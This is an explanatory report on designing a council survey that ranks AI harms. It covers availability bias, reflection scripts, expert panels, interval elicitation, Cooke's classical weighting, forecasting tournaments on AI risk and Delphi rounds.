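Priming moved estimates towards the base rate, but only when people had little else to remember. A lower estimate wasn't necessarily more accurate, because the right answer depends on how much better the description fits professors than other people. If it fits them five times as well, the chance that the person is a professor is about 52%; if it fits them 19 times as well, the chance is about 80%. Lee found clearer errors in two experiments where students could win a place in a lottery by drawing a red jelly bean. Without priming, about 45% chose a tray with 9 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. With priming, 24% did so in one experiment and 16% in the other.

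The experiments had only 84 to 115 students each, and psychologists have had trouble replicating many other priming effects. Hidden words would also be unacceptable in a public consultation. The council can instead ask residents to say how often each harm happens before ranking it. Asking about frequency first weakened the influence of stories in the German vaccine experiments. Lee's result with the nine-digit number is another reason to print the figures on the ranking form.

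### Structured reflection

The most direct tests of correcting availability bias come from medicine, where a doctor who has just seen one disease may mistake a similar one for it. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues studied 36 trainee doctors in Rotterdam in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). The trainees first judged whether the diagnoses of six cases were correct, then quickly diagnosed eight new cases. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses, and the trainees diagnosed these four again using structured reflection.

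*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the procedure. The doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. The doctor then does the same for other possible diagnoses.

The table gives the trainees' average scores out of 4.

| Trainees | Cases unlike recent ones | Cases like recent ones | Cases like recent ones, after reflection |
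|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in their second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| 18 in their first year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |

Second-year trainees did worse on the look-alike cases, consistent with availability bias, and reflection recovered three quarters of the loss. First-year trainees did better on the look-alikes and so showed no sign of the bias, but reflection improved their scores too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from taking a second look at any hard case. The experiment can't separate that benefit from a reduction in bias, because nobody reflected on the other four cases.

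Reading about a disease can have the same effect as seeing a case. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, had 38 trainees read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, the trainees scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that looked like the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that looked like the other disease. A resident who reads about a leak in the morning and ranks harms in the afternoon is in much the same position.

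Li, Cheng and Liu (2020), in *Availability Bias Causes Misdiagnoses by Physicians*, ran a similar experiment with 46 trainees. According to the review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, they found that availability caused errors that reflection couldn't always correct. But Redelmeier and Ng (2020), in *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, cite a review of 14 studies in which guided reflection often worked, while general prompts and workshops on bias had disappointing results.

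The procedure should also make people who rank harms look for evidence against their first answer. For example, a resident who ranks leaks first because she thinks they happen every week might realise that, if they did, the council would have received dozens of complaints.

But the doctors' page contained everything they needed for the right diagnosis, so a second look could reveal something they had missed. A resident who ranks harms from memory can only go back to the same memories, which include the news story, so she should have the table of base rates in front of her when she reflects. A diagnosis also has a correct answer, whereas a ranking depends partly on values, so the organiser can't assume that a resident's new ranking is better without asking why she changed it.

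Reflection also takes time. In Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), two doctors, Stephen Pauker and John Wong, objected that reflection is practical only if people use it selectively, and that nobody had shown how to tell when it's needed. Residents could hardly do the full exercise for eight harms, but they could do it for their first choice and one other.

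### Teaching what tells harms apart

Mamede and colleagues' 2020 experiment tested whether teaching could protect doctors in advance. It involved 91 second-year trainees at eight Brazilian hospitals:

1. Each trainee spent up to two hours on cases of either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. They compared possible diagnoses, listed the findings that told them apart and checked their answers against tables completed by experts.
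2. A week later, they read a case of either hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea.
3. They then diagnosed six new cases, three of which looked like hepatitis and three like bowel disease. All six were something else.

Everyone had therefore studied one group of diseases and recently seen an example from either the same group or a different one. The table shows average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

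| | Had studied this group of diseases | Had not studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Had just seen a look-alike | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Had not | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Having recently seen a similar-looking case had almost no effect on the accuracy of trainees who had studied the diseases, but it considerably reduced the accuracy of those who hadn't. Both groups had done the same kind of exercise, so the protection seems to come from knowing the particular diseases rather than from a general habit of thinking carefully.

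Even so, trainees who had studied the diseases scored only 0.40. Redelmeier and Ng also question whether the teaching removed the bias or made the cases easier. The difference matters little to a council that only wants better answers, but the council needs to know that each topic would require its own teaching, because learning about leaks wouldn't help residents judge scams.

People ranking harms need to distinguish common harms from merely well-known ones. For each harm, residents could ask who would notice if it happened, because leaks are much easier to notice than wrong benefit advice. They could then compare their answers with a table completed by the council's fraud team and a local advice centre. This adaptation is untested, and the medical experiment measured the effect of a single case after a week, not of a story that stays in the news for months.

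### General training about bias

Training games are the best-known evidence that people can learn to be less biased, but they didn't address availability. In two experiments, Morewedge and colleagues targeted these six biases:

- thinking oneself less biased than other people
- looking for evidence that confirms what one already believes (confirmation bias)
- explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their situation
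- relying too much on the first number one sees
- judging probability by resemblance to a typical case
- assuming that other people think and feel as one does oneself

The games reduced biased answers by 46% in one experiment and 32% in the other. Two or three months later, the reductions were still 35% and 24%. Everyone either played a game or watched a video, so without an untrained group we can't tell how much people would have improved just by retaking the tests. The lessons on judging by resemblance are the most relevant to harm rankings, because people who judge this way neglect base rates.

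*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) provides better evidence that such training affects real decisions. The researchers trained graduate students, then looked at how 290 students handled a business case with no reminder of the training. Trained students were 29% less likely to choose the biased solution, but the case tested only confirmation bias.

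The national risk analysts are more like people who rank harms, since their job is to identify the most serious risks to society. A 40-minute session reduced their confirmation bias, though more than a third of their answers still showed it. Heerma van Voss and colleagues mention that availability can lead analysts to overestimate disasters that are easy to remember, but they didn't test for this effect.

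The average effect of training is smaller than the games suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 41 randomised trials with students and found an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. None of the trials reviewed had a low risk of bias in its methods, and it's unclear whether the benefits last outside the classroom.

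An hour of general training is therefore hard to justify for residents who will rank harms once. It makes more sense for a panel that meets every year. The training would preferably include practice with base rates, as the forecasters' training in comparison classes did.

### A reflection script for a harm-ranking survey

The council could put the following questions on its form, beside the table of base rates. Nobody has tested them together, and the evidence for each comes from other kinds of judgement.

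| Line on the form | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Rank the eight harms. | Doctors begin structured reflection with a first diagnosis. |
| 2. How often does your first-ranked harm happen? Copy the range from the table, or write "unknown". | Thinking about probability reduced errors in Lee's experiments, but not when people had a long number to remember. |
| 3. Give one fact that supports putting this harm first and one that counts against it. | Reflection raised second-year trainees' scores from 1.55 to 2.03 in the 2010 experiment. |
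| 4. If it were as common as you first thought, what would you expect to have seen that you haven't? | Doctors also list missing findings, though nobody has tested this step separately. |
| 5. Give one or two reasons why the harm named here might deserve first place instead. Many people find this hard because they rarely hear about some harms. | Asking for ten reasons backfired in Sanna and colleagues' experiments, and asking for two did not. The backfire disappeared when people blamed their own lack of knowledge. |
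| 6. For each of these two harms, who would notice if it happened, and would you hear about it? | Knowing what distinguishes similar diseases protected trainees in Mamede and colleagues' 2020 experiment. |
| 7. Rank the harms again, and explain any change. | Trainees in the 2010 experiment diagnosed the cases again after reflecting. |

The organiser has to choose the harm named in line 5. If every form named wrong benefit advice, everyone would be nudged to rank that harm higher. It is fairer to pick one at random for each resident from the harms they ranked in the bottom half. If the forms are on paper, the facilitator can print a different harm on each one and tell residents to swap forms if they already ranked the printed harm near the top.

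## Choosing experts and asking for their estimates

The council's table has "unknown" beside scammers who pose as its assistant. The residents can't fill that gap by thinking harder, but people who work on the problem might be able to. The council could ask its fraud officer, the engineer who maintains the assistant, and an adviser from the local advice centre. All three know more than the residents, but each has seen a particular set of cases and will think of those when making an estimate.

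### Specialists and the cases they see

In *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments* (1983), Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risks of several diseases. The physicians were much more accurate but still overestimated the risks. In both groups, people who had met more people with a disease estimated its risk as higher. Physicians also gave higher estimates for diseases that medical journals covered more, even after the researchers controlled for the true death rate, but that result didn't hold up in a further analysis. The researchers suggested that experts and other people may think in similar ways but make different errors because they see different things.

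One recent case can be enough to bias an expert's judgment. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined how often doctors tested breathless patients for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. After diagnosing one, doctors tested these patients more often for ten days and then went back to their usual rate. First10EM's *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine* points out that doctors who had learned something from the case would have kept testing at the higher rate.

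Specialists may also see their own field in other people's problems. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 physicians from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four cases, and they tended to favour diagnoses from their own specialty even when the case lay outside it. *Availability, Wishful Thinking, and Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments for Patients with Suspected Bacteremia* found that doctors' estimates of the chance of a bloodstream infection varied with the past cases they recalled, and that wishful thinking may lead them to underestimate that chance for the patients an infection would hurt most. The council's engineer may similarly be reluctant to believe that the assistant leaks records.

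### Choosing a panel

If specialists overestimate the harms they work on, a panel of five security engineers and one benefits adviser will probably rank leaks too high. Additional engineers would share that error, while people from other fields would probably make different ones. The organiser should therefore identify the fields relevant to the listed harms, then recruit similar numbers from each, including people who see harms from the victims' side.

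Inviting experts is better than waiting for volunteers, who may have come forward because a harm already worries them. But invited experts also choose whether to take part. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes a survey in which the research group AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, that figure is too high. The survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues, and nobody knows whether that raises or lowers the result.

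Relying on volunteers was also an issue in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in forecasting threats to humanity. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of attention to such threats. Only 9% of the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, had attended one. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

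Choosing people for their knowledge can also select for their opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about it. If the second explanation is right, a panel of safety specialists would be made up of people who were worried before they studied the subject. An organiser can't tell which explanation is right, but can report how the panel was formed, who declined, and which harms each expert has dealt with in the past month.

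### Asking for a range

A single best guess doesn't show how uncertain an expert is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on the future of AI, about half of the variation in forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Best guesses alone would have captured only the disagreement.

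The usual remedy is to ask for a range, but people make their ranges too narrow. When they say they are 90% sure that a number lies within a range, it often does so only about half of the time. Experts aren't reliably better, because their ranges tend to be closer to the truth but also narrower. A four-step question goes some way towards correcting this:

1. What is the lowest number of residents that a fake assistant could realistically cheat next year?
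2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, in percent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking experts for the lower and upper ends of a range before their best estimate prevents that estimate from anchoring the range. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe an experiment by Soll and Klayman in which people were slightly less overconfident when asked for each end separately than when asked for the whole range at once, perhaps because each question led them to search their memory again.

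Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested formats like this on 79 experts, who estimated rates of infectious disease or the sizes of marine animal populations. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which is still overconfident, though much less so than in earlier studies. In the two studies that compared formats, the four-step question did better than one without the confidence step, but the size of the advantage was very uncertain, from almost nothing to a large effect.

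Because experts choose their own confidence level, the organiser has to put their ranges on a common scale. A simple method stretches or shrinks each side of the range:

new distance from best estimate = old distance × target confidence ÷ stated confidence

Suppose the fraud officer gives a low estimate of 20, a high estimate of 100 and a best estimate of 40, and is 60% confident that the range contains the true value. To reach a target of 80%, the distances from the best estimate to both ends grow by a third, and the range becomes about 13 to 120. If the engineer gives the same three numbers with 90% confidence, the range shrinks to about 22 to 93. The method is crude, and a lower end that falls below zero has to be set to zero.

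All the experts need to see the same wording. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance to full automation of every occupation only by 2098. In a public survey connected with the tournament, asking for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, produced estimates six orders of magnitude lower than asking for a percentage, so for a rare harm the question's format could affect the estimate more than the choice of experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts, but nobody had tested this.

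### Splitting a harm into steps

An expert who finds the total hard to estimate can split the harm into steps, estimate each one and multiply. Here are invented answers from the fraud officer about fake assistants.

| Step | Lowest | Best | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who come across a fake assistant in a year | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of them who believe it is real | 5% | 10% | 20% |
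| Share of believers who give it their bank details | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those who lose money | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The best estimates give 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 40 victims. But the fraud officer mostly meets people who fell for a scam, and rarely anyone who closed the page. If only 2.5% of residents would believe the fake, the total falls to 10, so that one error makes the answer four times too high even if the other rows are correct. Errors multiply here, as they do in the priority formula. If the officer's experience has also doubled the estimate of how many give their bank details, the true figure is 5 victims.

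Each step of the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total will have a range of roughly 10 to 160. If one vivid case has pushed every answer the same way, the errors will compound, and the range will be 2.5 to 640. The rule for withholding numbers would let the council show the first range but not the second, which spans a factor of 256. The council can make the errors more independent by giving the steps to different people. The engineer could estimate how many residents come across a fake, and a small test with volunteers could measure how many believe it.

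Splitting also makes disagreements easier to find. A well-known example comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar sets out in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable of this: 65%.
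- There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40%.
- Some of the systems then seek power with very damaging results: 65%.

Each figure assumes that the earlier statements are true, and multiplying the figures gives about 14%. Someone who disagrees can say which figure is wrong. But the result is sensitive to modest changes, since raising every figure by ten percentage points gives 25% and lowering them all by ten gives 6%.

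A chain like this covers only one route to the harm. Some residents might pay a fake fee without giving their bank details, and the council's four steps would not count them. Listing more routes fixes this, but it can inflate the total, as splitting privacy leaks did on the council's list.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

When experts disagree, the organiser can average their estimates equally or give some experts more weight. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate, so seniority alone is a weak basis for weighting. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, instead weights experts by how well they do on a test.

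Experts answer questions whose true answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each one, they give a value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. These three values divide the possible answers into four parts. Over many questions, the truth should fall in the four parts 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The model measures how far an expert departs from this:

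mismatch = sum over the four parts of: observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. To find it, the organiser multiplies the mismatch by twice the number of questions and looks the result up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, and is zero for an expert who spreads their probability evenly over the whole scale. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, divided by the sum of these products across the panel.

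Suppose three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and always give 50 as their middle value. The second column shows how many true answers fell in each of the four parts.

| Expert | Below, lower half, upper half, above | 90% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 20 to 80 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 89% |
| Engineer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 40 to 60 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 1% |
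| Adviser | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 to 90 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 10% |

The engineer's narrow ranges seem the most precise, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, and precision can't make up for that. The adviser's ranges contained every true answer, but only because they were too wide to be very informative. Equal weighting would have given the engineer a third of the total weight.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, so it needs to beat a plain average by enough to justify the work. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that, compared with a simple average of the experts' middle values, combining their full ranges reduced prediction error by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights. About half of the gain therefore came from using the ranges, which any organiser can do without testing the experts.

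Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours performance weights. A fairer test would use the questions the study was really about, but organisers rarely learn the answers to those, so researchers set the weights with some of the test questions and check them on the rest. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one question at a time and found that both performance weights and equal weights did significantly better than relying on the single best expert. Some differences between experts on ten questions are due to luck, so performance weights will probably lose part of their lead on new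 questions. A council with three experts and little time can reasonably use equal weights.

### Test questions for AI harms

Good test questions resemble the harms on the list and have reliable answers. Few AI harms are that well measured, but an organiser could adapt some of the figures already described:

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| In how many of 500 random benefit conversations did staff find wrong advice? | The council's own check, before anyone publishes it |
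| How many injury crashes per million miles will Waymo's driverless cars have in the next reporting period? | Waymo's mileage and its crash reports to regulators |
| What share of injury crashes do people not report to the police? | The US road safety regulator's estimate |
| How many complaints will the FBI receive next year about cryptocurrency scams of the type it associates with AI? | The FBI's annual figures |

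Experts may already know a published figure, so unpublished results and forecasts make better tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding forecasting contests on AI questions that resolve within six to 24 months and recording how accurate each type of forecaster is. The questions should also cover all the panel's fields. If most were about cars, the weights would favour transport specialists, who may know nothing about welfare benefits.

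Testing experts on harms with good records will always have limits, because the council least needs experts for those harms. Someone who is well calibrated on crashes may be badly calibrated on scams that nobody counts. Test questions are more useful for identifying experts whose ranges are far too narrow than for choosing a single expert to believe.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

An organiser might also consider asking skilled forecasters instead of specialists. The 2022 tournament included 89 experts on various threats and 80 superforecasters. Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Hadshar gives the median forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*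 covers 38 shorter-term questions that have since resolved.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Average probability given to what AI went on to achieve on four tests | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Probability given to AI's gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

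Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts' smaller error does not necessarily vindicate their fears, because they also expected too much progress in green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups.

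Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI was in the long run. An organiser therefore has little reason to prefer someone's estimate of catastrophe because they have a good record on test scores.

After four months of discussion, the groups still disagreed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when the outcome would come too late to prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. The superforecasters were also subject to social influence. They were better at predicting each other's answers, which may only mean that they belong to a small group that talks a lot.

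Recent forecasts are closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups expected AI to reach tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and a model had passed three hours before the survey closed. Experts' forecasts were further off a few months earlier. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, their median forecast for AI's score on a hard coding test was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new model scored 33% soon after that survey closed, though on only 15 problems.

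These questions are about what AI can do, and nobody has a comparable record for estimates of how often it causes harm. But the tournament's results support keeping probability separate from priority. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. Yet when they had an extra $10,000 to divide between risks, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded. An organiser who inferred their priorities from their probabilities would have wrongly ranked nuclear risk above AI.

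### Risk models built from experts' estimates

Researchers have begun to combine ranges, steps and expert panels into full models of AI risk. The most detailed come from an organisation called SaferAI, which explains its general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors:

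yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The team first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on a hacking test. For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts gave their answers as ranges, in two rounds with a discussion in between. A simulation repeatedly drew values from those ranges to get a range for the total. Language models playing experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and a human expert checked them for implausible values.

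In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. Experts disagreed more as the hacking tasks got harder. They also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. An organiser who uses a similar model should therefore look for evidence on the quantities first. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

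The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but they usually predicted smaller increases in the quantities and were more certain. This comparison can't show whether either group was biased, because nobody knows the true values. If a famous attack had made both groups overestimate the damage, they would have agreed and both been wrong. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also studies language models as stand-ins for expert panels, mentions earlier work by Mueller and colleagues in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's and showed a positive bias relative to them. Those human ratings may themselves be distorted. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of availability.

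Language models have become good forecasters where answers can be checked. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, although a team of all 274 systems did much worse. Because the choice of system matters, the council should give simulated experts the same test questions as human experts before using the simulated estimates to fill in the "unknown" beside fake assistants.

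## Delphi and other group rounds

Suppose the council's fraud officer, engineer and benefits adviser give very different estimates of how many residents fake assistants will cheat next year. The council could average the three estimates, or first let the three people learn from one another. But in an ordinary meeting, the most senior or most talkative person may decide the answer. Methods such as Delphi try to avoid this by letting people see each other's answers and reasons but make their own estimates in private.

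### Delphi, round by round

Delphi began at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the 1950s. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classic version, which would work like this for fake assistants:

1. Panellists name the issues they think matter, such as fake websites, text messages and cloned voices. The organiser turns these into a questionnaire.
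2. Each panellist answers it privately.
3. The organiser sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Panellists can then revise their estimates. Anyone whose estimate lies outside the quartiles may have to explain why, and the organiser passes the explanation on without a name.
4. The panel repeats the third step until the answers settle. The group's estimate is the mean or median of the final answers.

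Most organisers skip the open first step and write the questions themselves. This saves time but gives panellists less chance to point out what the organisers have missed.

Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 panellists with different kinds of knowledge, and think three rounds of estimates are generally enough. The evidence for these numbers is thin. Two studies compared groups of three to 11 people and found no clear difference in accuracy. Erffmeyer and colleagues found that estimates improved up to the fourth round, while Brockhoff found that they improved up to the third and then got worse. Panellists also tend to drop out after each round.

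Rounds make the most sense for questions that have a right answer, such as how many people a scam will cheat. Value weights don't have one, so the council can run rounds on frequency and severity but collect the weights once, in private.

### Adding a discussion

The IDEA protocol puts a discussion between two private estimates. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

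1. Panellists investigate the question and privately give a first estimate, usually a range in the four-step form described earlier.
2. The organiser shows them all the answers without names, and they discuss the differences. A facilitator asks what evidence could explain the highest and lowest answers, and checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way.
3. Each panellist privately gives a second estimate.
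4. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so the panel never has to agree.

A discussion lets people ask each other questions. If the engineer mentions that a fake website had 400 visits, the adviser can ask how many came from automated programs. But a confident speaker can influence the others even if nobody knows which estimate the speaker gave.

Like IDEA, the older nominal group technique has people estimate, talk and estimate again. Rowe and Wright found two studies in which it was more accurate than Delphi, one in which it was less accurate and three with no notable difference. They saw no compelling reason to prefer it to Delphi, especially since Delphi doesn't require everyone to meet. These results are only a rough guide to IDEA, which also asks for ranges and gives the facilitator a larger role.

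### What averaging can't remove

Averaging works well when people make different errors, because some guesses are too high and others too low. It does nothing about shared error, which most members of a group make in the same direction. If b is the shared error, s is the spread of people's individual errors and n is the number of people, then:

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

The formula assumes that individual errors are independent. It is easiest to use for harm estimates on a scale of powers of ten, where an error of 1 means an estimate is ten times too high or too low.

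Suppose news about a fake assistant in another city has led people to overestimate the number of victims about sixfold, so b is 0.8. Individual estimates also vary widely, with s equal to 1.

| People | Shared error (b) | Expected squared error | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.64 | 19-fold |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 8-fold |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 7-fold |
| 272 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 6-fold |
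| 5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 4-fold |

The first few people reduce the error a lot, but going from 20 people to 272 makes almost no difference. In the last row, five people who have learned something that halves their shared error do better than 272 people who haven't.

Another round won't reduce shared error unless someone brings in new information. Suppose the council adds a librarian and a bank's fraud investigator to its panel. Only the engineer knows that the council found two fake assistants last year and that they had just 400 visits between them. The fraud officer had assumed that 5,000 residents would come across a fake. With 400 visitors and the officer's other figures, about three people would lose money.

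The table shows how the panel's estimates might change with two kinds of feedback. All the figures are invented.

| Panellist | First estimate of victims | Second estimate, after seeing only the median | Second estimate, after seeing everyone's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Librarian | 30 | 35 | 6 |
| Fraud officer | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Benefits adviser | 60 | 50 | 15 |
| Bank investigator | 80 | 60 | 30 |
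| **Median** | **40** | **40** | **8** |

When panellists saw only the median, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's answer stayed at 40. The one person with good evidence moved towards the others' mistaken estimates. When the panellists saw the engineer's reason, the median fell to 8. That figure could still be wrong, because the engineer knows only about the fakes that the council found.

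### Whether rounds improve accuracy

Rowe and Wright counted studies that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. But their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

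The count of 12 studies to two makes the case for Delphi look stronger than it is. Only five of the 12 reported significant improvements, and two of those may have used the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better more often than not, by too little to be significant, or only under certain conditions. In one of the two studies that went against Delphi, Gustafson and colleagues found that Delphi groups became less accurate on seven of eight questions. Many of the studies also used students as participants and did not have them exchange reasons.

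People may improve because they think again. In some experiments, people who saw others' estimates before answering a second time were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than control groups who answered again without seeing them. Expecting feedback may also help. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, which had work groups forecast sales, some of the largest improvements came in Delphi's first round, before anyone had seen the others' answers. Rowe and Wright suggest that people may think harder when they know others will use their estimates.

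Rounds help least when everyone knows the same things. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe gave 227 people ten factual questions on which no participant had special information. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, though Delphi beat ordinary meetings on two questions. Sniezek also found no advantage for Delphi when panellists had the same information. We'd expect this if the main benefit of rounds comes from sharing knowledge.

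Repeated rounds can make estimates less accurate when nobody on the panel knows much about the subject. Jolson and Rossow ran separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Each panel's estimates became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on other questions. If the council asked five benefits advisers to estimate hacking attempts, repeated rounds might only make them more comfortable with a poor guess.

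### Feedback of reasons and feedback of numbers

In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright tested three kinds of second round, in which people saw only the group's averages, only the others' reasons, or nothing. Those who saw reasons improved the most. They were less inclined to change their forecasts than the other two groups, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The other groups made bigger changes, which didn't tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

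An organiser therefore can't judge a round by how much people change their minds. Averages can pressure people to conform even when answers are anonymous. Rowe and Wright recommend sending panellists the average along with reasons from everyone, not only those with extreme estimates, because people who give the same number may have different reasons. If five people put leaks first after reading the same news story, they share one piece of evidence, and the organiser would learn this only from their reasons.

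Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to change their minds for good reasons when the group is varied and protects minority opinions. In the example, the panel needed both an engineer who knew about the 400 visits and a way for that fact to reach the others even though four of the five disagreed with the engineer's estimate.

But a reason can also be a vivid story, such as the bank investigator's account of a pensioner who lost everything to a fake assistant. Feedback then spreads the story to panellists who had never heard it. As with the residents' table, the organiser can ask for a frequency beside each example and give every reason about the same amount of space.

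### The study of 272 experts

The largest Delphi study of AI risks is the survey that used the MIT repository's 24 categories. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through invitations, referrals and a self-nomination form. The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

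In the later rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's ratings, anonymous comments from other panellists, and AI-written summaries of those comments. They could then change their ratings. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save time, which also made it easy to keep an answer without reconsidering it.

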